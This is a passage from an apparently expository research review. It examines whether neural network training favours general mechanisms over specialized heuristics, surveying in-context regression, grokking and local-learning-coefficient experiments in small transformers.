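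A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a mechanism has k stages, its output is the product of their strengths, and the loss is half the squared difference between that product and 1. If every stage starts at strength x = 0.01, gradient descent with very small steps increases each one at the rate

dx/dt = x^(k−1) (1 − x^k).

With one stage, x reaches 0.9 in about 2 units of time. With two it takes about 5, with three about 100, and with four about 5,000. So a one-stage heuristic would be learned long before a three-stage planner began to work. If heuristics already supply 99% of the output, the planner is trained only on the remaining 1%, and its three stages need about 10,000 units of time to supply it. The posterior doesn't depend on these training times. Adam would shorten the training times because it enlarges steps where gradients are small, but gradient noise could then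 hide the weak signal.

However, SGD may not have to build each stage from scratch. A network that predicts the consequences of moves can use those predictions for other tasks, and a rule for scoring positions is already a useful heuristic. If looking one move ahead reduces the loss a little and looking two moves ahead reduces it further, SGD can build search gradually. Whether such a path exists depends on the data and the architecture, and can't be inferred from λ or the final loss.

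Researchers could separate the two questions by planting a planner in a network and continuing to train it. The study of narrow networks does something similar by running Langevin dynamics both from random weights and from weights near the correct answer. Suppose the planted planner survived training and reached a lower loss than networks trained from random weights, and those networks never developed search. The problem would then be that training found no path from random weights to search, and more data alone might not fix that.

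## Experiments in which the general and the specialized solution differ in loss

Nobody appears to have planted a planner in this way, but small transformers that learn linear regression allow a controlled comparison between a general and a specialized solution. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison. Both solutions have exact formulas, the experimenter chooses the number of tasks, and the specialized solution always has the lower loss on the training data.

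Each task is a hidden rule, a vector w of eight numbers. A sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), in which x is a random vector and y is w·x plus noise of variance σ². The network predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Its weights don't change within a sequence, so it has to infer the rule from the sequence, which is called in-context learning. The experimenters draw M rules from a Gaussian distribution before training and reuse them throughout, so the network can memorize them. It can't memorize the sequences, because x and the noise are new every time.

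Ridge regression finds the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the pairs so far plus σ² times the squared length of w, and uses it to predict the next y. It does not use the list of M rules. The memorizing estimator stores all M rules. It computes each rule's total squared error E on the pairs so far, weights the rule in proportion to exp(−E/(2σ²)), and predicts with the weighted average of the rules. If σ² is 0.125 and one rule's total squared error is 1 higher than another's, its weight is about 55 times smaller.

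Both estimators are Bayesian: each gives the best estimate of w within one sequence under its own prior. Ridge assumes that w comes from the Gaussian, and the memorizing estimator assumes that it comes from the list of M rules. The unknown in the free energy formula is instead the network's parameters, and the posterior over them concerns which of the two estimators the network implements.

Memorizing helps most early in a sequence. A few noisy pairs supply the seven bits of evidence needed to tell 128 rules apart, whereas determining eight unknown numbers takes at least eight pairs. On new rules, ridge regression has the lowest possible loss. As the number of stored rules, M, grows, they fill the space more densely and the gap in loss between memorizing and ridge regression shrinks.

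### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 128 million sequences each, varying M, the number of rules in the training data. With up to about 64 rules, the networks matched the memorizing estimator and did badly on new rules. With more rules, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with 32,768 they predicted about as well as ridge regression even on new rules. Each of the 32,768 rules still appeared in about 3,900 training sequences.

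The researchers then added sequences without adding rules. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, two or four times as much data made the networks more like the memorizing estimator and less like ridge. Above the threshold, the extra data made them more like ridge, although a solution with lower training loss existed. Larger batches and longer training gave the same threshold. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold of about 2,900 rules, which did not change with eight times as much data.

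Weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, lowered the threshold. Increasing the dimension of the rules from 8 to 32 raised it roughly fourfold. Widening or deepening the small network also raised it, but widening the large one made no difference.

Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on a finite list of rules and one that received a new rule with every sequence. When the list had more than about 8,000 rules, the averaged network's loss was nearly as low as that of the two original networks, which suggests that both were in the same basin. With shorter lists, the averaged network's loss was much higher, which rules out a straight downhill path between the two networks, though a curved one may exist.

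### A general solution that appears and gives way

Carroll and colleagues tracked two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters throughout training. They varied the number of rules, M, from 1 to 32,768, and also trained with an unlimited supply of rules. Each network trained for 150,000 steps on 153.6 million sequences. Every longer list of rules contained the shorter ones, so the researchers could compare all the networks on the same task.

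At the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 rules approximated the memorizing estimator, and those trained on 362 or more approximated ridge. Networks trained on 182 or 256 rules fell between the two. With 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge and then rose again as the networks moved from the general solution to memorizing, a pattern known as transient generalization. Networks trained on fewer than about six rules memorized without first approaching ridge.

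| Rules (M) | Step at which loss on new rules was lowest | Sequences seen by then | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 2.6 million | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | 9.4 million | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | 15 million | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | 30 million | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | 35 million | Ridge |
| 4,096 | 150,000 | 154 million | Ridge |

To trace each network's path through training, Carroll and colleagues recorded its predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout and reduced the predictions from all the networks to the two directions in which they varied most. The second direction separated ridge from memorizing. As M rose, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning back, and above the threshold they went to ridge and stayed there. This kind of analysis can produce bends from random drift alone, but Carroll and colleagues trust these bends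 because they coincide with the rise in loss on new rules.

Wherever the two solutions competed during training, more training favoured the specialized one. Greater task diversity favoured the general solution, but more samples did not. This is the opposite of the claim that enough data will replace specialized heuristics with a general mechanism. The free energy formula predicts this shift from the general to the specialized solution when the general one has higher loss and lower λ.

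### The measured loss and λ

To test that explanation, Carroll and colleagues needed the differences in both loss and λ between the two solutions. They computed the loss difference directly from the two formulas, and it shrank as M increased, as expected. Because λ is defined for a network rather than a formula, they estimated it for the fully trained transformers, which they used as proxies for the two solutions.

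At low M, the memorizing networks had a lower λ than the ridge networks. Their λ rose with M and overtook ridge's at about the values of M where transient generalization began. This fits the explanation well. Memorizing has the lower loss in both cases, but with very few rules it also has the lower λ, so ridge never has an advantage. With more rules, memorizing has the higher λ, and ridge can come first.

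Above M = 32, the estimated λ of the memorizing networks stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues call this plateau surprising, since storing 128 rules ought to take more parameters than storing 32. They suggest that the trained networks may only partly approximate the memorizing estimator. If the plateau is real, a growing λ can't explain why networks with 128 rules took nearly five times as long to move away from ridge regression as those with 32. With equal constants, the gap in loss would have to shrink about fourfold to account for the delay.

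The estimates are fairly rough. The sampler used nβ = 30, whereas the standard choice for a training set of this size would be about 8 million, so it measured degeneracy at a much coarser tolerance than the posterior would. Some of the sampling runs for the final low-M networks had not settled. The λ of ridge came from networks trained with very many rules. Since λ depends on the data, it may be different on the distribution with only 64 rules, where the general and specialized solutions compete.

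Tracking λ during training gave mixed support. For some intermediate M, the estimate jumped at about the time the network left the ridge solution, as expected if it was moving to a more complex one. For M closer to the threshold, the jump was faint or absent. The estimate also fell late in training in all the networks, possibly because many internal weights collapse towards zero, and this fall could have hidden a jump.

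### Why ridge persists above the threshold

The memorizing estimator always has a somewhat lower loss than ridge when the list of rules is finite, so in the Bayesian account it should eventually replace ridge at every finite M. Above the threshold, it didn't. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations without choosing among them: the networks may lack the capacity to memorize so many rules, they may need more training, they may lose the ability to change late in training, or SGD may not follow the posterior here.

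The networks have 2.65 million parameters, so λ is at most 1.3 million. If the constant terms are equal, the posterior can still prefer ridge after 153.6 million sequences only if ridge's loss exceeds the memorizing solution's by less than about 0.16 nats per sequence. At M = 362, the sixth prediction alone produces a much larger gap. Five pairs leave three of the eight directions undetermined for ridge, which adds about 3 to its expected squared error, while an exact memorizing estimator has almost always identified the rule. With a noise variance of 0.125, this raises ridge's loss by about 12 nats per sequence. For the posterior to still prefer ridge, the constant terms would have to favour it by about 1.8 billion nats, or about 700 per parameter.

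If the architecture can implement the memorizing estimator accurately, then the posterior switched from ridge regression to that estimator long before training ended. In that case, a shortage of samples can't explain why the network stayed with ridge, although SGD may still need more steps to switch. The same calculation suggests that the network also lagged behind the posterior below the threshold. At M = 128, the posterior of a learner that knows the noise level should have switched within about 1.6 million sequences, but the network's loss on new rules kept falling until about 15 million.

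Limited capacity is not an obvious explanation either. A list of 362 rules contains only 2,896 numbers, though a network must also compare them with the sequence, which may be harder than storing them. Carroll and colleagues also trained smaller transformers, including one a quarter as wide with roughly a sixteenth as many weights, and found only slightly lower thresholds. If storage capacity determined the threshold, it should have dropped much further.

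Lack of training time seems a more promising explanation, but the evidence is ambiguous. At M = 362, 512 and 724, the loss on new rules was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900. This pattern could come from a very slow drift away from ridge over the remaining 110,000 steps or from noise around a flat minimum.

### A Bayesian model fitted to the networks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, expressed the trade-off as a formula that they could fit to trained networks. They studied regression and two other problems. In one, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The general method counts the balls of each colour drawn so far and adds one to each count, while the memorizing method works out which training urn is in use. In the other, the network labels a noisy item,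 either by finding a matching item earlier in the sequence or by recalling a label from training.

Their model treats the network's prediction as a weighted average of the general and the memorizing predictor. The weights come from the log odds in favour of memorizing,

γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) log 2,

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss. K_mem and K_gen measure the complexity of the two predictors. To estimate them, the researchers compressed a short computer program for each predictor, together with any stored tasks it needed, and took the smallest file size. The fit supplies α, β and γ.

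The first term is the evidence from training. An ideal Bayesian learner would accumulate evidence in proportion to N, but network losses usually fall as a power law, so Wurgaft and colleagues assume that each further training step adds less evidence. If α were 0.5, a hundred times as many steps would add only ten times the evidence. The second term is a penalty on the longer program, which does not grow with N but does grow with the number of tasks, because the memorizing program has to store them all.

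For each setting, they fitted the three parameters to networks trained on 4 to 4,096 tasks, using 80% of the combinations of N and number of tasks and holding back the rest. The model closely matched the networks' predictions on both the fitted and the held-out combinations. Over 72 sets of conditions, the average R² for regression was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the other two problems scored similarly high on their own measures. When they fixed α at zero, the model switched to memorizing much too early, which agrees with the arithmetic above. When they removed β, the model penalized memorizing much too severely.

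These fits support a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they are not evidence for λ, because the penalty doesn't grow with log n. The penalty would belong to the constant term of the free energy formula, and the evidence term has no counterpart in that formula unless n is an effective number of samples smaller than the real one. In three of the labelling conditions, the two programs were about equally long by the complexity measure, although the networks clearly tended to memorize at low diversity, so the researchers multiplied the general program's size by five.

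The model predicts that a network switches from the general solution to the memorizing one when the log odds reach zero, and that the time of this switch grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks with up to 128 tasks for 100,000 steps. To look for the switch with more tasks, they extended training to 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million steps for 512. The observed times did grow faster than the number of tasks, and the last two switches came even later than the model predicted. A network that has kept its general solution for 100,000 steps may therefore lose it with twenty or a hundred times as much training.

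Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that, above the threshold, more data pushes networks towards ridge. Raventós and colleagues based that conclusion only on the distance from ridge. In regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that predictions moved closer to both ridge and the memorizing estimator during training, but faster towards the memorizing one. Both measurements can be right, since a network that is becoming more accurate may approach two similar targets at once. The dispute is about what happens later in training. Wurgaft and colleagues extrapolate from the drift and think these networks would probably turn away from ridge eventually, though it might take a very long time.

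Their own runs give some reason to be cautious about this extrapolation. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway between the two solutions. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted path, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. A Bayesian posterior has no learning rate, so the model can't account for this sensitivity.

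Networks with wider feedforward layers also memorized more at a given number of tasks and training steps. The fitted β fell roughly exponentially with width, which in the model means that the complexity penalty is weaker for larger networks. The widest of these layers had only 512 units, but if the trend continued, scaling up the network would favour specialized solutions unless the data also became more diverse.

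### Markov chains and other extensions

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence for a capacity limit in a different problem. Its tasks are ten-state Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities.

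What two-layer transformers learned depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, they memorized the chains without ever learning to count transitions. With more, they first learned the general method of counting transitions and later switched to memorizing. The time before this switch rose steeply with the number of chains, and the fitted curve goes to infinity at about 7,000. Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last above that number. As a separate check, they measured the fraction of chains each network memorized and found that it would reach zero at about 5,000. They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits during training and the upper one to the networks' capacity.

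A simplified model of the memorizing circuit supports the second explanation. The number of chains it could usefully memorize grew about exponentially, up to a limit, with the size of the internal vector that identifies the chain. That number fell tenfold when the researchers removed one hidden layer from the part that turns this vector into predictions. With more training chains than that, the best memorizing solution the network can represent no longer has a lower loss than the general one, even on the training chains. The free energy formula then gives no reason to expect a switch to memorizing, so a lasting general solution is consistent with it.

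This may not carry over to the regression experiments. Seven thousand chains contain 630,000 independent probabilities, far more than the 2,896 numbers in 362 regression rules. Gibson and colleagues also used transformers an eighth as wide as those of Carroll and colleagues. The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because no experiment can show that a network would keep its general solution forever.

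Two further studies reproduce the effect of task diversity in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily whatever the number of tasks, but the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while holding the total at 1.2 million training sequences, so more tasks mean fewer examples of each. Accuracy on new tasks still improves as the number of tasks grows. In one of the study's two learners, accuracy on the training tasks falls at the same time, as it would if diversity were moving the learner from the specialized solution to the general one.

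### From lists of rules to text

All these experiments use a fixed list of tasks, which are usually equally common and unrelated except that they come from the same distribution. Text has no such list, and Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure its diversity, so nobody can say whether pretraining is above or below this kind of threshold.

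The lack of a fixed list matters because the memorizing estimator has the lower loss only when tasks recur. If every document contained a new problem from the same family, M would be infinite and the general mechanism would have the lowest loss at every sample size. More data would then favour it, as claimed. If the corpus mostly repeats familiar problems, more data should favour storing their solutions. Web text presumably contains both repeated problems, such as standard contracts and school exercises, and new ones.

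If some tasks were more common than others, the single crossover would probably become many small ones, with the posterior favouring networks that store the most common tasks first, like the pieces of knowledge in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. The network would still need the general mechanism for the rarer tasks, but the share of samples they account for would shrink as the amount of data grew. If the k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the same calculation gives about ten times as many stored tasks for a hundred times as much data, and the share of samples that need the general mechanism falls to a tenth of what it was.

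Language tasks overlap, so whether a mechanism counts as general or specialized depends on how the tasks are defined. Knowing one regression rule gives a network no information about the next, but translating a letter and summarizing it both depend on grammar and vocabulary. A mechanism that parses French is general if each French sentence is a task, and specialized if each language is a task. More text could favour general mechanisms at one of these levels and specialized ones at another. The regression experiments have only one level, so they can't show whether this happens.

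Evidence from language doesn't settle whether training favours the general or the specialized solution. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), many studies report that in-context regression survives a change of distribution, but a recent one found that in-context learning on language data generally succeeds only when the data resemble the training data. An experiment by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis is a closer parallel to search and heuristics. Its language models learned either a bag of heuristics or the underlying grammar, depending on how diverse and complex the data were. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off may explain this result, but they have not fitted their model to it.

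Researchers could make the data in a regression experiment much more like text by giving the rules unequal frequencies and adding new ones throughout training. They could then test each rule separately to see whether the network memorizes the common rules but keeps using ridge regression for the rare ones, and whether the boundary between the two groups moves with n at the predicted rate.

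## Experiments in which both solutions fit the training data

In the regression experiments, the specialized solution had the lower training loss whenever the list of rules was finite. On some arithmetic tasks, a memorizing network and a general one both fit the training data almost perfectly, and a network can switch to the general solution long after it has memorized the data. Power and colleagues reported this delayed switch in 2022 and called it grokking. It is the closest experimental match to the claim that a general mechanism displaces specialized ones when their losses tie.

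### Adding numbers on a clock

Most studies of grokking use modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network trains repeatedly on some of the p² possible pairs, and the researchers test it on the rest. In the original experiment, which *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces, p was 97 and the training set was a random half of the 9,409 pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but almost none of the others. Much later, its accuracy on the others jumped to 100%.

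Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network computes after the jump, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes their finding. The network represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/p, for a few whole-number frequencies k. It uses trigonometric identities to combine the sines and cosines for a and b into those for a + b. For each frequency, it then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. A wrong answer can score nearly as high at one frequency, but adding the scores over several frequencies widens the gap.

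This mechanism is general, but it isn't search in any useful sense. It scores every possible answer, but so does any classifier, even one that has only memorized the training pairs.

### Which solution is more degenerate?

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), another version of their basin-selection paper, derives formulas for λ in a two-layer network that learns modular addition. Each of the K hidden neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and each of the p outputs is a weighted sum of these squares.

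They model memorizing as a phase in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the output weights change. λ is then half the number of output weights that independently affect the loss, so λ is at most pK/2. In the general solution, each active neuron adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ. The neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, and the formula subtracts one because scaling the input weights up and the output weights down can leave the function unchanged.

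The main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. At this width the random features are linearly independent, so the memorizing solution has the maximum value, pK/2.

| Solution | Active neurons | λ from the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, first layer frozen | 1,024 | 27,136 |
| General | 1,024 | 80,896 |
| General | 343 | 27,097 |
| General | 105 | 8,295 |

If all the neurons are active, the general solution has about three times the λ of the memorizing one, so its degeneracy can't explain why it wins. The general solution has the lower λ only if it uses at most 343 neurons, about a third of the total.

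The comparison is also uneven, because it counts both layers for the general solution but only one for the memorizing solution. The theorem for the frozen network assumes that the network fits all 2,809 pairs, which would leave it nothing to learn, but 1,024 fixed features can't in general reproduce even the 1,124 training answers exactly. The value of 80,896 is also too high for this task. The training loss is a sum of 1,124 × 53 = 59,572 squared errors, so by the rule for sums of squares λ should be at most about 29,800 for either solution. A memorizing network that can adjust both layers probably comes close to that limit. The general solution would then have the lower λ if it used fewer than about 377 neurons, which is nearly the same threshold as before.

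So the sign of the difference depends on how many neurons the general solution uses, and the evidence is mixed. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated λ of the trained network rose in proportion to its width, even though networks of every width generalized. They concluded that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with spare neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same periodic computation in circuits ranging from a few neurons to nearly the whole network. Circuit size depended on the learning rule and varied little between random starts. The λ of a trained network therefore partly reflects how it was trained.

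The measurements during training agree better with the Bayesian account. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ from the training pairs alone, and it closely followed the loss on the held-out pairs, falling as the network began to generalize. But when they changed only the sampler's settings, estimates for the same network varied by orders of magnitude. The fall is therefore evidence that the generalizing solution has a lower λ, but not of how much lower. In a small side experiment on a different task, fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada found that a wide memorizing network had a lower λ than a model that generalized. The two models had different architectures, so this is weak evidence about two solutions within one network.

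### Preference and timing

Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution has the higher posterior probability from when SGD reaches it. The network trains on the same 1,124 pairs throughout, so the sudden jump in accuracy can't be due to the more probable solution changing as the number of training examples, n, grows.

The timing also depends on the learning rate, among other things. For runs that eventually generalized, Cullen and colleagues averaged the gap between training and held-out accuracy over all of training. Higher learning rates reduced both this average and the peak in the estimated λ. The researchers suggest that a large learning rate steers SGD away from the less degenerate solutions, but they present this as an interpretation and haven't derived it from the theory.

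To look for a crossover in n, researchers have to change the number of training pairs and compare the networks that result.

### The critical dataset size

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) compared a mechanism that memorizes the training data with a general one. Their explanation of grokking relies on weight decay. A network can reduce its loss by making its output scores larger, and so more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training should therefore favour whichever mechanism produces larger scores from weights of a given size. The memorizing mechanism needs larger weights as the training set grows because it has more pairs to store, while the general one doesn't. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient.

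To check this, they measured each mechanism separately. Networks trained on random answers could only memorize, and they needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew. For networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the size of the dataset.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose its general solution. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs for p = 113, then continued training on a smaller subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, even though the general solution already fit every pair in the subset. This drop occurred at a sharply defined subset size, which was the same for different strengths of weight decay.

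This reversal is stronger evidence than the original delay, because these networks started with the general solution and then moved away from it. A network that memorizes from the start may not have reached the general solution yet.

Near the critical size, the two mechanisms can also coexist. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 networks clearly ended with a mixture of the two mechanisms, and one of these reached 83% accuracy on held-out pairs. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before generalizing fully.

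Here, more data favours the general mechanism over the memorizing one, as the claim says, but for a different reason. In the equal-loss crossover formula, both solutions stay fixed as n grows. In modular addition, the memorizing network must store each new training pair, so new samples act like new tasks.

Specialized heuristics don't have to grow in this way, because a rule for mazes with long corridors works as well on the thousandth such maze as on the first. A set of heuristics may therefore have no critical dataset size unless the new data include new kinds of input. This is the main reason to doubt that grokking is a small-scale version of a switch from heuristics to search.

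### How far the result holds for other tasks

Later experiments confirm that the amount of data strongly affects how soon networks generalize. In modular addition, *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found that networks took about 3,500 steps to generalize near the critical size, but only about 500 with more data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained on only a fifth of the pairs because the delay disappears with larger training sets. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 297 of 356 completed runs grokked, and under the fitted law, doubling the data cuts the time to generalize to about a quarter.

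The critical size depends on the optimizer's settings as well as the data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) trained networks on 20% of the pairs for p = 127. The networks found the general solution with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized with 0.005. Near the boundary, both solutions can be stable, and the optimizer's settings determine which one the network reaches.

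The role of weight decay is also unsettled. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports a minimum strength of weight decay below which networks fail to generalize however long they train. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. They suspect that gradient descent also has a bias towards small weights.

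There must also be a general solution that the network can represent with small weights. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies tables in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column, such as the table for modular addition. It considers the networks with the smallest weights that fit the visible cells by a fixed margin. The paper proves that every such network fills in almost all the hidden cells correctly for modular addition and a broad family of related operations, given any fixed fraction of visible cells and a large enough table. No learning method can do this for a typical random table of this kind.

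They also scrambled the addition table for p = 97 by renaming its rows, columns and symbols. Written as a polynomial, the scrambled rule has about 9,100 terms, but all 30 networks trained on such tables generalized, with a median accuracy of 100%. The 24 networks trained on tables without this hidden structure fitted their training cells and got less than 0.14% of the rest right. A network can learn the renaming in its input and output weights, so the length of the polynomial is a poor guide to what the network can learn. These results also concern the size of the weights, which is part of the prior in the Bayesian formula, and they don't compare λ.

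### Reports of grokking in language models

Pretraining differs from these experiments in two ways that weaken the comparison. It uses most of its text only once, and its loss stays well above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A mechanism that predicts better can therefore always reduce the loss further, whereas in grokking the memorizing solution leaves almost no loss to reduce.

A frontier model also can't memorize its whole corpus. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 3.6 gigabytes. They cite one such model that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size,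 it would be far too large to store. A model that can't store every sample could still rely on heuristics that compress the text.

Morris and colleagues use the word "grokking" for what happens when a dataset exceeds this capacity. They trained models on text datasets of different sizes and measured memorization as the number of bits a model saves in encoding a text, compared with a larger reference model trained on much more data. Models memorized until they reached capacity. On larger datasets, they memorized less and learned more reusable patterns. This change occurs as dataset size increases, as in the experiments of Varma and colleagues, and it doesn't show a delayed switch within a training run. It happens because the models lack room to memorize, whereas a small network on modular addition switches even though it has already memorized every training pair.

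Li, Fan and Zhou made the most direct search for a delayed switch in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist subject. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed near its final value. To measure generalization, they gave each checkpoint light instruction training and tested it on standard benchmarks.

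Li and colleagues found no single moment at which the model began to generalize. But they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, and found that accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later. After the loss levelled off, similar texts also took increasingly similar routes through the model's experts, except in the last layer, where the routes diverged. They interpret this as a move from storing individual texts to sharing computation between them.

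Some of this pattern follows from how they formed the groups. They sorted the training texts by when the loss on each text settled, and the questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct. This sorting should itself produce a plateau in one curve and a later jump in the other, so the evidence lies mainly in the matching between groups. Their routing measures correlate with benchmark accuracy at above 0.9 in absolute value, but over fewer than ten checkpoints, and any quantity that changes steadily during training could correlate almost as strongly.

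Their definition of memorization is a bigger problem because, as they point out, the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it. In that case, the model predicts the text well because of what it learned from other texts, which would count as generalization in a grokking experiment. So the study shows that benchmark performance can improve after the loss on related text has stopped falling, but it doesn't identify two mechanisms with equal loss or show that one replaced the other.

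Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect no sharp switch in language models. In modular addition, a network can either memorize the answer for each pair of numbers or use the trigonometric algorithm, and their explanation requires that nothing in between works well. Predicting text involves many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how quickly a network learns them. Heuristics of increasing breadth could lie between a memorized sentence and a general procedure, and each could replace narrower ones without the network ever learning to search.

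## Local learning coefficients measured in language models

If a general mechanism replaces heuristics because it is more degenerate, the network's λ should fall while its loss stays level or falls. If it replaces them because it fits the data better, despite having a higher λ, then λ should rise. A rise is weak evidence for the second explanation, because λ should also rise in a network that keeps learning facts and phrases. A fall would be more informative, but new knowledge could hide it. If replacing heuristics with search lowered λ by a million while newly learned facts raised it by ten million, λ would still rise by nine million.

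### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about three million parameters, trained on text from the Pile. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression, with a new rule for every sequence, so it could not memorize a fixed set of rules. They divided each run into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the network's behaviour.

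| Training steps | What the language model learned | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one | Rises |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens | Rises |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token | Falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Rises |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found | Roughly level |

An attention head is the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head predicts "Dalloway". The induction head relies on another head, in the first layer, that attends to the previous token. This mechanism is general, since it works for names that never occurred in training. It isn't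 search, because it copies an answer without comparing alternatives.

The LLC's fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is the closest match to the predicted pattern. The LLC fell while the first half of a general copying mechanism was forming, and rose again as the second half formed. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to interaction between heads, but they don't have an explanation for it and describe a full theory of such falls as an open problem.

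The LLC of the regression network fell for much longer, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, after the network had learned to infer the rule from the sequence. During the fall, many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, which made its output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. The network's predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The LLC therefore fell while the network became less general, which is the opposite of what the claim would lead us to expect.

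The experiments also don't show that degeneracy causes the changes in behaviour. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), calls the evidence for a link suggestive, and its title replaces the preprint's "drives" with "and".

### One attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole network doesn't show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated it separately for each of the 16 heads in the same kind of language model, letting only that head's weights vary. To see what a head did, they replaced its output with its average and collected the thousand predictions that worsened most.

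At the end of training, the second-layer heads with low λ followed simple rules, such as induction or matching closing brackets to opening ones. Heads with higher λ had memorized phrases, and the more they had memorized, the higher their λ tended to be.

This is perhaps the closest published measurement in language models to a comparison of general and specialized mechanisms, and it suggests that the general ones are more degenerate. But an induction head predicts repeated text and a phrase head predicts common expressions, so neither could replace the other at the same loss. The sample is small, since the second layer has only eight heads. The comparison also leaves out the λ of the first-layer heads that an induction head depends on. That omission would matter more for a planner, which would probably need many heads working together.

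Wang and colleagues also found signs that a more general mechanism partly replaces stored phrases during training. They estimated λ on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple phrases. On this text, the λ of the first-layer phrase heads began to fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the same stage in which the LLC of the whole network fell. At step 8,500, one of these heads helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, it helped a second-layer head match nested brackets.

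This looks like a small case of a general mechanism taking over parameters that had held specialized knowledge. However, at least some of the phrases moved elsewhere. For example, a second-layer head took over predicting "ago" after a length of time. At the end of training, Wang and colleagues still classified 11 of the 16 heads as phrase heads, including the ones that match brackets. The network had added general mechanisms while keeping its stored phrases.

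Their measurements also confirm that λ depends on the data. The two induction heads had nearly the same λ on the training text, but on computer code one head's λ was much higher. When Wang and colleagues disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters.

### Pythia models and compression

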